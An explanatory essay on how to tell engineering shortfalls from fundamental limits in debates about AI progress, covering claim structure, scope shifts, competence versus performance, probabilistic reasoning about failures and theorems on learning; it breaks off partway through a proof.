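# Optimists and pessimists on AI progress: telling an engineering shortfall from a fundamental limit

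## The two sides and the two kinds of claim

Since about 2020, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have built programs that write fluent text, working software and correct solutions to hard mathematical problems, but still make mistakes no competent adult would make. Optimists expect present methods, with more work, to match human beings at nearly all intellectual tasks, while pessimists expect those methods to stall short of that. (Both words concern capability only, and many optimists in this sense fear what they expect.) When a system fails at a task, the cause may be an engineering shortfall, which more or better work on the same kind of system would remove. Or it may be a fundamental limit, meaning that no system of that kind can do the task to a given standard with given resources. The goal most often in dispute is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition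 but roughly means a machine with the breadth of a human mind.

### An exchange in 2026

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. They sorted the evidence into tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. Another San Diego group found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they took real humans for human. The next tier is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models meet both tiers, but they don't claim that models have reached the top one, revolutionary scientific discovery. They answer the objection that these models invent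 facts by saying that people have false memories too.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, depend on people to set and check their tasks, and change their answers when someone rewords the question. In one comparison they cite, people and models often agreed on the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin, people withheld judgment and the models still gave confident ratings. They discount the mathematical successes as fast search and recombination of known techniques.

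Both lists can be true at once, because an undependable system can still win a gold medal. Chen and colleagues compare the models with an individual human, who makes mistakes and has gaps, while their critics judge them by robustness and reliability in unfamiliar conditions. So the two sides disagree mainly about what "general intelligence" requires, and another test score would not settle that. The critics' subtitle, "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", suggests that no system of this type could ever qualify. Their list does not support a claim that strong, because it describes only systems that existed in 2026.

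### Milestones and limits

A milestone claim has the form "no system does X yet; one will by year Y". Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, made one in 2026 when he put himself at "70 to 80% there" and predicted AGI "within the next couple years", as R&D World reports. A limit claim has the form "no system of class C can do X to standard S with resources R", or in symbols:

¬∃ s ∈ C such that s does X to standard S within R

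A claim of a fundamental limit has no date, but it has four parts: a class of systems, a task, the resources allowed and a standard of success. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes an example from a 2022 essay by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". The class is systems trained only on language, and the task is human intelligence. The resources are practically unlimited, since LeCun and Browning add that training until the heat death of the universe would not help. Only the standard, "approximate", is vague.

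A milestone claim fails if year Y passes and nobody has built the thing, whereas a limit claim fails as soon as someone exhibits one working system of the right class, an existence proof. Widening the class or raising the resources makes a limit claim stronger, because it rules out more. For example, a limit on all computers applies to every language model, but a limit on one language model doesn't establish a limit on the others. Raising the standard makes a limit claim weaker, because fewer performances count against it.

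Speakers easily switch between the two kinds of claim. On 4 July 2026 LeCun (2026) wrote on X that "we still don't have level-5 self-driving cars", meaning cars that need no human driver anywhere. That sentence would remain true only until someone built one. At the RAISE conference the same month, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he used the lack of such cars to support a much broader conclusion: "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world." This is a limit claim about every model that predicts raw data, whether words or pixels. The lack of level-5 cars alone cannot establish that claim, which must rest mainly on LeCun's separate argument about how machines should represent the physical world.

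### What goes into the class slot

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units loosely inspired by neurons. Nearly all current LLMs use one network design, the transformer. It turns each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and compares those lists with one another in layer after layer. LeCun, in a publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, describes this comparison, called self-attention, as the core of the design. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next.

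Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. In an example from the Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the network is given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" and produces probabilities for the next word. A separate program works out which parameters contributed to the error and adjusts them slightly to make the actual next word ("deserved", say) more likely. Developers then train the network further on conversations and on human ratings of answers.

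A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer and read that text as it continues. A reasoning model is one trained to do this at length. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model r1 by giving an existing model hard problems and, when it got one right, training it to do more of what it did.

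Most people use a model through a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that supplies tools, memory and checks. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. Outside, the harness reads each slip, carries out the request and selects what information to send back. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant Claude Code, more than 500,000 lines that did not include the model. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program performs it.

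A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for one ability. GSM8K, for instance, has over eight thousand elementary-school word problems.

### "Language models cannot plan"

With this vocabulary, a sentence that sounds like one claim comes apart into several.

| Class of system | Task | Standard | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer that must answer at once | Work out a plan of a hundred dependent steps | Every step right | One pass through a fixed number of layers |
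| Any transformer language model, reasoning models included | The same plan | Every step right, on every attempt | As long a chain of thought as the model can hold |
| Any system with a language model inside, tools and scaffold included | Run a week-long office project | Good enough to leave unattended | About an employee's weekly wage |
| Any model that has learned from text alone | Clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen | As well as a ten-year-old on the first request | Unlimited text |
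| Any computer | Find the shortest plan for every problem in a large family | Always the shortest | Time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size |

Demonstrating an agent that ran an office project unattended for a week refutes the claim about models with scaffolds, but does not affect the claims about kitchens and shortest plans. One can consistently accept the claim about transformers that answer at once and reject the one about reasoning models. Carlini lists "LLMs have finite computational depth" among the lines people draw, and notes that chain of thought already partly crosses it. The single-pass claim may still be strictly true, because chain of thought gives the model more steps and its success is therefore evidence against a different claim.

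Current evidence on the office project is mixed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that the best LLMs are improving at breaking large goals into steps but are still often unreliable on long tasks. This describes current LLMs and does not show that LLMs in general cannot do such a project.

The resources slot causes confusion even in debates that aren't about language models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human beings are not general intelligences. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, because the first assumes unlimited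 R and the second assumes a human lifetime. The standard slot can vary just as much. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World notes that his test for it was modest, requiring only an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

### Scope shift

A scope shift happens when someone moves from a claim about one class of system to a claim about a wider or narrower class without saying so. Optimists and pessimists both do this, and the scaffold gives both an opportunity to do it.

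Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a co-author of the reply to Chen and colleagues, has argued for over two decades that neural networks alone will not suffice. In March 2022 he proposed combining them with symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit, hand-written rules. Infobae reports that, in an interview published on 7 November 2026, he said that companies have been doing this since late 2023 by wrapping their models in conventional code, and that none will admit it. If he is right, the success of a product like Claude Code refutes the claim that no system containing an LLM can do this work, but not the claim that no LLM can do it alone. An optimist who credits the bare model with the whole product's results has changed the scope of the claim. A pessimist has also changed it if they first say that LLMs cannot do a job and then, when an LLM with a scaffold does it, classify the result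 as something other than an LLM's.

How much of the credit belongs to the scaffold is an open empirical question. The 98.4% figure does not answer it, because lines of code do not measure competence. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, says the model now supplies the subject knowledge, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. He also recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps in a loop would lose its way. Both observations are consistent with models and scaffolds having improved together.

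Headlines can also change the scope of a claim. In late November 2026 IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported LeCun's view that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He calculates that a child's eyes deliver roughly as much data in four years (16,000 waking hours at 2 megabytes a second) as all public text contains, about 100 terabytes. Equal quantities cannot show that text is too little, so his argument depends on the further premise that text captures only a narrow slice of what there is to know. A day later CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố* ran the story in Vietnamese under a headline that applied the claim to *language models*, a wider class, since developers can also train them on images, sound and simulated environments. CafeF also presents LeCun as rebutting Meta's AI chief, who had just forecast superintelligence in little more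 than a year. Both men could be right, because the forecast sets a date but does not restrict the system to text.

### Grades of "cannot"

Even with all four slots filled, "cannot" can be a stronger or weaker claim. In the strongest sense, a task is logically impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936, for example, that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In a weaker sense, a task is computationally intractable, meaning that a method exists but needs too many steps. If the work doubles with each added item, a hundred items take about 10³⁰ steps, and a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Lowering the standard, for example by accepting a good plan instead of the best one, may remove the difficulty. If brains are computers of some kind, both limits apply to people too, so they cannot by themselves explain why a machine fails where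 a person succeeds.

Other tasks are out of reach physically or economically. Carlini gives the example of vacuum tubes. A million of them can't physically fit into a square inch, but computers escaped that limit by switching to transistors. He finds no comparable physical law for LLMs, only limits that people proposed and then had to revise. Funding can also run out. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then fell by half within five more. Although the rockets had worked, nobody had walked on the moon since 1972 when Carlini wrote in 2025. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) makes an economic argument of this kind: even if the models improve, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Someone could accept that argument and still think the method would eventually succeed.

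At the weakest grade, a suitable system exists in principle but present training does not find it. Marcus described an early case to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In 1998 he trained small networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. They generalised to some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so no training example had 1 as its last digit. A network of that kind can copy odd numbers if someone sets its connections correctly, but nothing in the examples steered training towards those settings.

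Most of the dispute about LLMs concerns this last grade, where whether a failure counts as a shortfall or a limit depends on how someone defines the class of systems. A failure that reinforcement learning fixes was a limit of "networks trained only to predict the next word" but a shortfall of "transformers". Carlini says he was fairly certain around 2021 that next-word prediction would never produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs, and he was wrong even about the narrower class.

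### Who holds what

LeCun has been the most categorical critic, though the class of systems he criticizes has changed. In 2022 he criticized systems that learn only from language. In May 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). On 1 April 2026 he told an audience that LLMs are not the future of the field (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026), and in July he extended the criticism to generative models in general. In Seoul that October, he granted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, where he said sequences are predictable, but said they fall short in the physical world (IT之家, *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*).

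Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributes the shortfall to how models learn. He said in late 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Transformer quotes him as saying that an age of scaling has given way to an "age of research again, just with big computers". But he is hard to class as a pessimist, because he argued in 2023 that in learning to predict text well, a network learns a model of the world.

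François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can use training data to increase a system's skill without giving it any general ability to reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument. By 2024 he was calling LLMs a dead end on the way to AGI, though he accepted that they would become more useful. Mitchell is more cautious. She says that the models' uneven performance arguably comes from intrinsic limitations of LLMs, and that whatever internal models of the world they have are unlike ours. This is a much weaker claim than saying that LLMs will never reach AGI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is unusually careful to limit its claims to transformer-based LLMs. It accepts that scaling improves them and argues only that better benchmark scores are no evidence that they meet the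 structural requirements of general intelligence.

Among the optimists, Brockman expects a unified model design to produce AGI, but says that AGI will still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training.

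Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls LeCun's doubts about scaling "more or less consensus". That is one journalist's impression, and it is hard to square with Amodei's remarks a month later. It may also overstate the agreement, because few optimists now propose only to make the same network bigger. They would also add reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolds. An argument against "just scaling" does not refute that position until someone shows that it applies to the additions too.

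### Two questions about the future

Whether language models will reach AGI is a separate question from how soon any system will, so a low estimate for language models does not imply a late date for AGI. For example, one forecaster might give LLMs a 10% chance of reaching AGI by some year and all other approaches 40%. If the two chances are independent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%. A second forecaster might give LLMs 40% and everything else 5%, which makes the total 43%. The two disagree sharply about which approaches are likely to work, but they should give nearly the same chance of AGI by that year.

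Real people hold such mixed views. Marcus told Hoffmann that a better idea than the LLM "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet reports Chollet's complaint that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI "by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention to LLMs. That complaint makes sense only if there was another route to AGI. Carlini believed that something fundamental would eventually stop LLMs from growing exponentially in capability, though he admitted that he had no idea what, and he still thought AGI was possible within three years.

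Conversely, someone can just as coherently believe that transformers, properly trained, can do everything a human mind does, but that the money or the data will run out first, so reaching that point will take decades.

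## What a success or a failure can show

One working system is enough to refute a claimed limit, but failures are weaker evidence that the limit exists. If a hundred language models fail to plan a long journey, the next might still succeed, and so might one of the hundred with a different prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities, since the system has displayed them, but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the system's best performance.

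One example is a test of computer hacking. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows it was given, which are programming errors that let data spill outside its reserved memory. A project called Naptime then built a new scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The original 5% therefore reflected the scaffold as well as the model.

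The asymmetry reverses when the standard is reliability. One failure refutes the claim that a system gets a task right every time, and no run of successes proves it, but successes can support a slightly weaker claim. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 independent trials without an error only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 such trials without an error are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A single successful demonstration refutes "language models cannot plan" but not "language models cannot plan dependably".

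Establishing a limit takes an argument about how the systems work. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives one: if a system cannot tell two inputs apart, it must respond to both in the same way, so it will fail whenever they require different responses. For example, a program that receives only black-and-white photographs cannot sort red apples from green ones of the same brightness, however well it is trained. Without such an argument, according to the paper, a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

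Dated forecasts are easier to settle, but a missed date is mostly evidence about the speed of progress. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) recounts that in 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By the end of 1967 the forecast was wrong, but that did not show that computers were incapable of championship chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997.

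### How far a failure should move anyone

Failures still count for something, and a little probability shows how much. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a fundamental barrier blocks a task and that present systems merely fall short. If there is a barrier, a system is certain to fail. If there is only a shortfall, it will still probably fail, say with a chance of 80%, because unfinished technology fails at most hard things. After seeing a failure, the probability of a barrier is

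(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

Now suppose that researchers make a serious attempt to repair the failure, one that would succeed three times in four if the problem were only a shortfall. If the attempt fails too, the probability becomes

(0.56 × 1) / (0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.25) ≈ 0.83

| What happens | Chance if there is a barrier | Chance if there is a shortfall | Probability of a barrier afterwards |
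|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| The system fails | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| A serious repair then fails | 100% | 25% | 83% |
| A serious repair then succeeds | 0% | 75% | 0% |

The original failure multiplies the odds of a barrier by 1.25, while the failed repair multiplies them by 4. Matching one failed repair would take more than six further failures, and they would have to be independent, which failures of one system on similar tasks rarely are. Trying to fix a failure is therefore a much better way to tell a barrier from a shortfall than observing the failure itself.

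A failed repair is weak evidence of a barrier if the repair was unlikely to work anyway. If it had only a 10% chance of working even on a shortfall, its failure would raise the probability of a barrier from 56% to only 58%. Rewording a prompt once is often a repair of this sort. Successes need checking too, because leaked test answers can make a system appear to succeed despite a barrier. If the chance of that were 5%, an apparent success would leave the probability of a barrier at about 8% instead of zero.

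### The first-step fallacy

Optimists tend to go wrong by treating an early success as the start of a continuous road. In the 1950s, researchers on machine translation soon had programs that could look words up in a mechanical dictionary, and many of them felt that a working translator was just around the corner. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied in 1960 that they had solved many problems but only the simplest ones. (He was hardly neutral, since an appendix to the same report, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, goes on to argue that the goal was out of reach.)

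The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy". In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) writes that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. His brother Stuart, an engineer, used the example of a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon, as Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Hubert Dreyfus's main example in 1965 was chess. In 1958 Simon and two colleagues, who had not finished debugging their chess program, wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still missing. The program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

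A modern example is a chart that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in 2024. It matched successive models to human levels, from preschooler up, and placed an automated AI researcher six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) beyond GPT-4. Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* objects that he invented the human scale and that nobody knows whether the right distance is five, six or ten orders of magnitude.

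An optimist can fairly reply that the hill and the tree are loaded examples, because everyone already knows that they don't reach the sky or the moon, whereas how far AI methods can go is still in dispute. An early success does not guarantee a later one, but it is some evidence for it, and the evidence grows if the same method keeps overcoming obstacles that people expected to stop it. Experts had told Portside's writer that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) could never program, but by 2024 programming was among the strongest skills of LLMs. The optimist's reply is strongest when the steps ahead resemble those already taken, and weak if researchers happened to solve the easy problems first, which was Bar-Hillel's complaint.

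### From "fails now" to "cannot"

Pessimists make the corresponding mistake when they take a present failure for a permanent one. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots now play table tennis, so if Papert reports him fairly, Dreyfus mistook a limit of the computers of his day for a limit of all computers. In terms of the probabilities above, someone who reasons this way assumes that a failure is very unlikely unless there is a fundamental limit, because engineers would already have fixed a mere shortfall. That assumption is usually false for a young technology.

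A careful pessimist can reply that the argument rests on more than the fact of failure, because some failures persist when researchers enlarge the network, change its design or give it far more data. The case for a barrier is stronger still if a theory of how the systems work also predicted which tasks would cause trouble. This is a good reply, and it can be tested against a failure that seemed to meet those conditions. But first one has to know whether the systems lacked the ability or had it and failed to show it.

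### Competence and performance

Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does on a given occasion (its performance). A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. Yet infants stare longer at a puppet show when an object in it floats unsupported, which suggests that they do expect objects to fall and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

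Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines should make the same allowances, and he draws three rules from experiments on image recognition. One is to put human limits on the machine. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures so that networks would misclassify them even after the pictures had passed through a model of the human retina, and these pictures also misled people who saw them briefly. Without that limit, changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify a picture, which makes people and networks look deeply different.

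Another rule is to test people under the same limits as the machine. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from that list, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

The remaining rule is to fit the task to each subject, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. People recognize an object in a cropped image until the patch shrinks to a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of networks had seemed to decline smoothly, but the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

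Language models raise similar problems. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence but seldom question whether its failure shows incompetence. They describe an experiment by Hu and Frank in which asking a model which of two sentences was more grammatical often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to them, because the question also tested whether the model could make explicit judgments about grammar. Too little computation can also cause failure. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed with a longer chain of thought, and much of the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is about whether models failed because the length of their answers was capped.

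Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in software or on the web, may stop for more mundane reasons, such as a server failure or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends small tests in which a person clears such obstacles. That is sensible if the question is whether the agent can do the rest of the work. But if the disputed claim is that the agent can work unattended, these tests involve a different class of system, an agent with human help.

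An optimist could abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on some temporary obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle actually lower performance and that it be separate from the ability in question. Researchers can at least partly test both conditions by removing the obstacle and trying again.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Firestone found a parallel in convolutional neural networks, an older design for image recognition that slides small filters across a picture.

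### A failure and its repair

In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The researchers described a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, in which information passes only from input to output, to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. Firestone applied his three rules and found no superficial explanation, so he judged the difference probably deep, though he allowed that another test might still reveal the ability.

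Three years later the claim looked too broad. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) found that certain transformers already trained on other images could judge sameness almost perfectly, even for kinds of image not included in their training on the task. But transformers have a different design, so their success could not show whether convolutional networks could do the same.

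Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, answered that question by keeping the network designs of 2018 and changing how they trained them. They used ten versions of the task, each with its own type of shape. Ordinary training looks for one set of parameters φ that makes the total error across all the tasks as small as possible:

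minimise Σ Lₜ(φ), where Lₜ is the error on task t

Their alternative, called meta-learning, looks for a good starting point θ, from which one small adjustment suits the network to any of the tasks:

minimise Σ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the size of the step in the opposite direction. A starting point that works for every type of shape should capture sameness, which is what the tasks have in common.

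Ordinary training and meta-learning used the same images. Networks with ordinary training mostly stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance, even on types of shape they had trained on. A six-layer network with meta-learning was almost perfect on those types. Gupta and colleagues then left one type of shape out of training and tested the network on it, repeating this for each type. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for all but three types. On the hardest of those it was still above chance, while much larger networks with ordinary training had stayed at chance.

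This refutes the claim that convolutional networks cannot learn a general notion of sameness, at least to that standard. It does not show that they learn as quickly as people. By the numbers given, the training set held roughly 100,000 images, and in each round the network could practise on four to ten labelled examples before answering. The 2018 claim may therefore still hold if it is limited to learning "efficiently". A two-layer network stayed at chance on most of the shapes, so success required enough layers as well as the new method.

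Firestone may have been right that the networks of 2018 lacked the competence, and not just the chance to show it. But they lacked it because of how people had trained them, and their design did not rule it out. All the earlier attempts had varied the network's size or layout but kept to ordinary training, so their failures were not independent. Counting each one as separate evidence would have greatly overstated the case for a fundamental limit.

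### Shifting standards

A success can settle an argument only if both sides keep to the standard they started with. The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. Millière and Rathkopf describe a related habit, mechanistic chauvinism, of dismissing a machine's success because it used a method unlike ours. They ask instead whether the method is general. A program that looks up sums in a giant table cannot add, but one that has learned a procedure for any sum can, however strange the procedure. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of human ability.

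However, people can have a good reason to change their minds about a test. As Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that a person who can do one sophisticated task can usually do many others, and that this does not hold for machines. Deep Blue showed that playing chess well, a fair sign of wider intelligence in people, is not one in computers. Someone who learns this can reasonably ask for a better test, but if they had said that no computer would ever play championship chess, they were still wrong.

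Optimists lower the standard for success at least as often. In the 1960s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby announced that a geometry program had proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, using a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years" had missed. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote around the year 300.

Names can also make success easier to claim. Mitchell objects to benchmarks with titles such as "Reading Comprehension". Such titles led to headlines about computers reading better than people, when the programs had only beaten hired online workers on one narrow set of questions. She also mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that cars already on sale would qualify.

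The human side of a comparison can also be weak. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a study of 195 medical questions from Reddit, in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good but only 22% of the physicians'. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, so their replies are a poor guide to how well doctors do with patients in a clinic.

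Optimists and pessimists should both write down what would count as success or failure, and by what date, before the result comes in. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu compares Zitron, a critic who has repeatedly predicted that AI progress would stop, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who kept predicting extremely fast progress. Either can follow a missed forecast with a similar one for a later date, but the original forecast was still wrong.

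### Questions to put to any result

Readers can ask of any new success or failure which class of system it concerns, what standard the testers applied, what they varied and what repair anyone has tried. An experiment on nested sentences, which Millière and Rathkopf also discuss, shows how much the answers can matter. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects when other clauses separated them.

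The study compared the accuracy of language models that had received no examples of the task with that of human volunteers who had received instructions, practice and feedback. Because both the kind of subject and the amount of preparation differed, the comparison could not show which caused the gap. In 2023 Lampinen addressed this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the volunteers had faced.

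## Proofs about learning and computation in general

Some arguments for a limit on AI start from theorems about every computer program, or about every program that learns from examples, so if such an argument succeeded, no new network design would get round it. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by where they place the obstacle. Some imply that no program could produce language at a human level. According to others, such a program may exist, but it would take impossibly long to run or no learner could find it from a feasible amount of data. His other two categories cover claims that language models are too simple to represent such a program and claims that human language is not computation at all. When he restated the arguments precisely, many turned out to be about learning. LeCun's complaint that language models have no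 model of the world is an example. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the question is whether training on text would produce it.

Most of the theorems below are sound. What people dispute is the step from the theorem to a claim about real machines.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose theorems a program could list, leaves some true statement unproved. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "the system cannot prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, G has no proof in it, so G is true.

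The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) defends a version of it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program M captures everything a human mathematician can establish.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G(M) that M cannot prove.
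3. The mathematician can see that G(M) is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that M cannot, and M did not capture the mathematician after all.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much. To know that G(M) is true, the mathematician has to know that M is consistent. Without knowing this, the mathematician can prove only the conditional statement "if M is consistent, then G(M)", which M can prove too. By supposition, M reproduces all of the mathematician's reasoning, so knowing that M is consistent would mean knowing that this reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Nobody has shown that about human reasoning, and there is some evidence against it. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that seemed sound to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

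Even a successful argument would cover only machines equivalent to ordinary computers. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose believes thinking may be a computational process that no ordinary computer can carry out. If so, the argument would not apply to a machine that used the same physics as the brain.

### The Ingenia theorem

A more recent proof has much more practical conclusions. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation, but claim to prove that machine learning cannot produce anything like it in a realistic amount of time.

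They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect samples of human behaviour that contain no errors, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, only those in a smaller set Bₛ are human-like in situation s. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find, from the samples, a program A of at most K bits such that

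Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and each situation takes 1,000 bits to describe. With a margin of 1/n², a program that chose correctly 50.0001% of the time would pass. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with some probability δ(n), which may be equally small.

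To show that this easy-looking problem is hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here someone receives samples of bit strings with yes-or-no labels, together with a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

- some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or
- no program of at most k bits predicts the labels better than a coin toss, apart from a vanishingly small margin.

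The task is to say which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for doing it would also give fast methods for a very large family of problems, and most computer scientists believe that those have none. (That belief is unproven, so the result is conditional on it.)

The proof then works by contradiction. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

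1. Give M the samples from the puzzle, as if they were human situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
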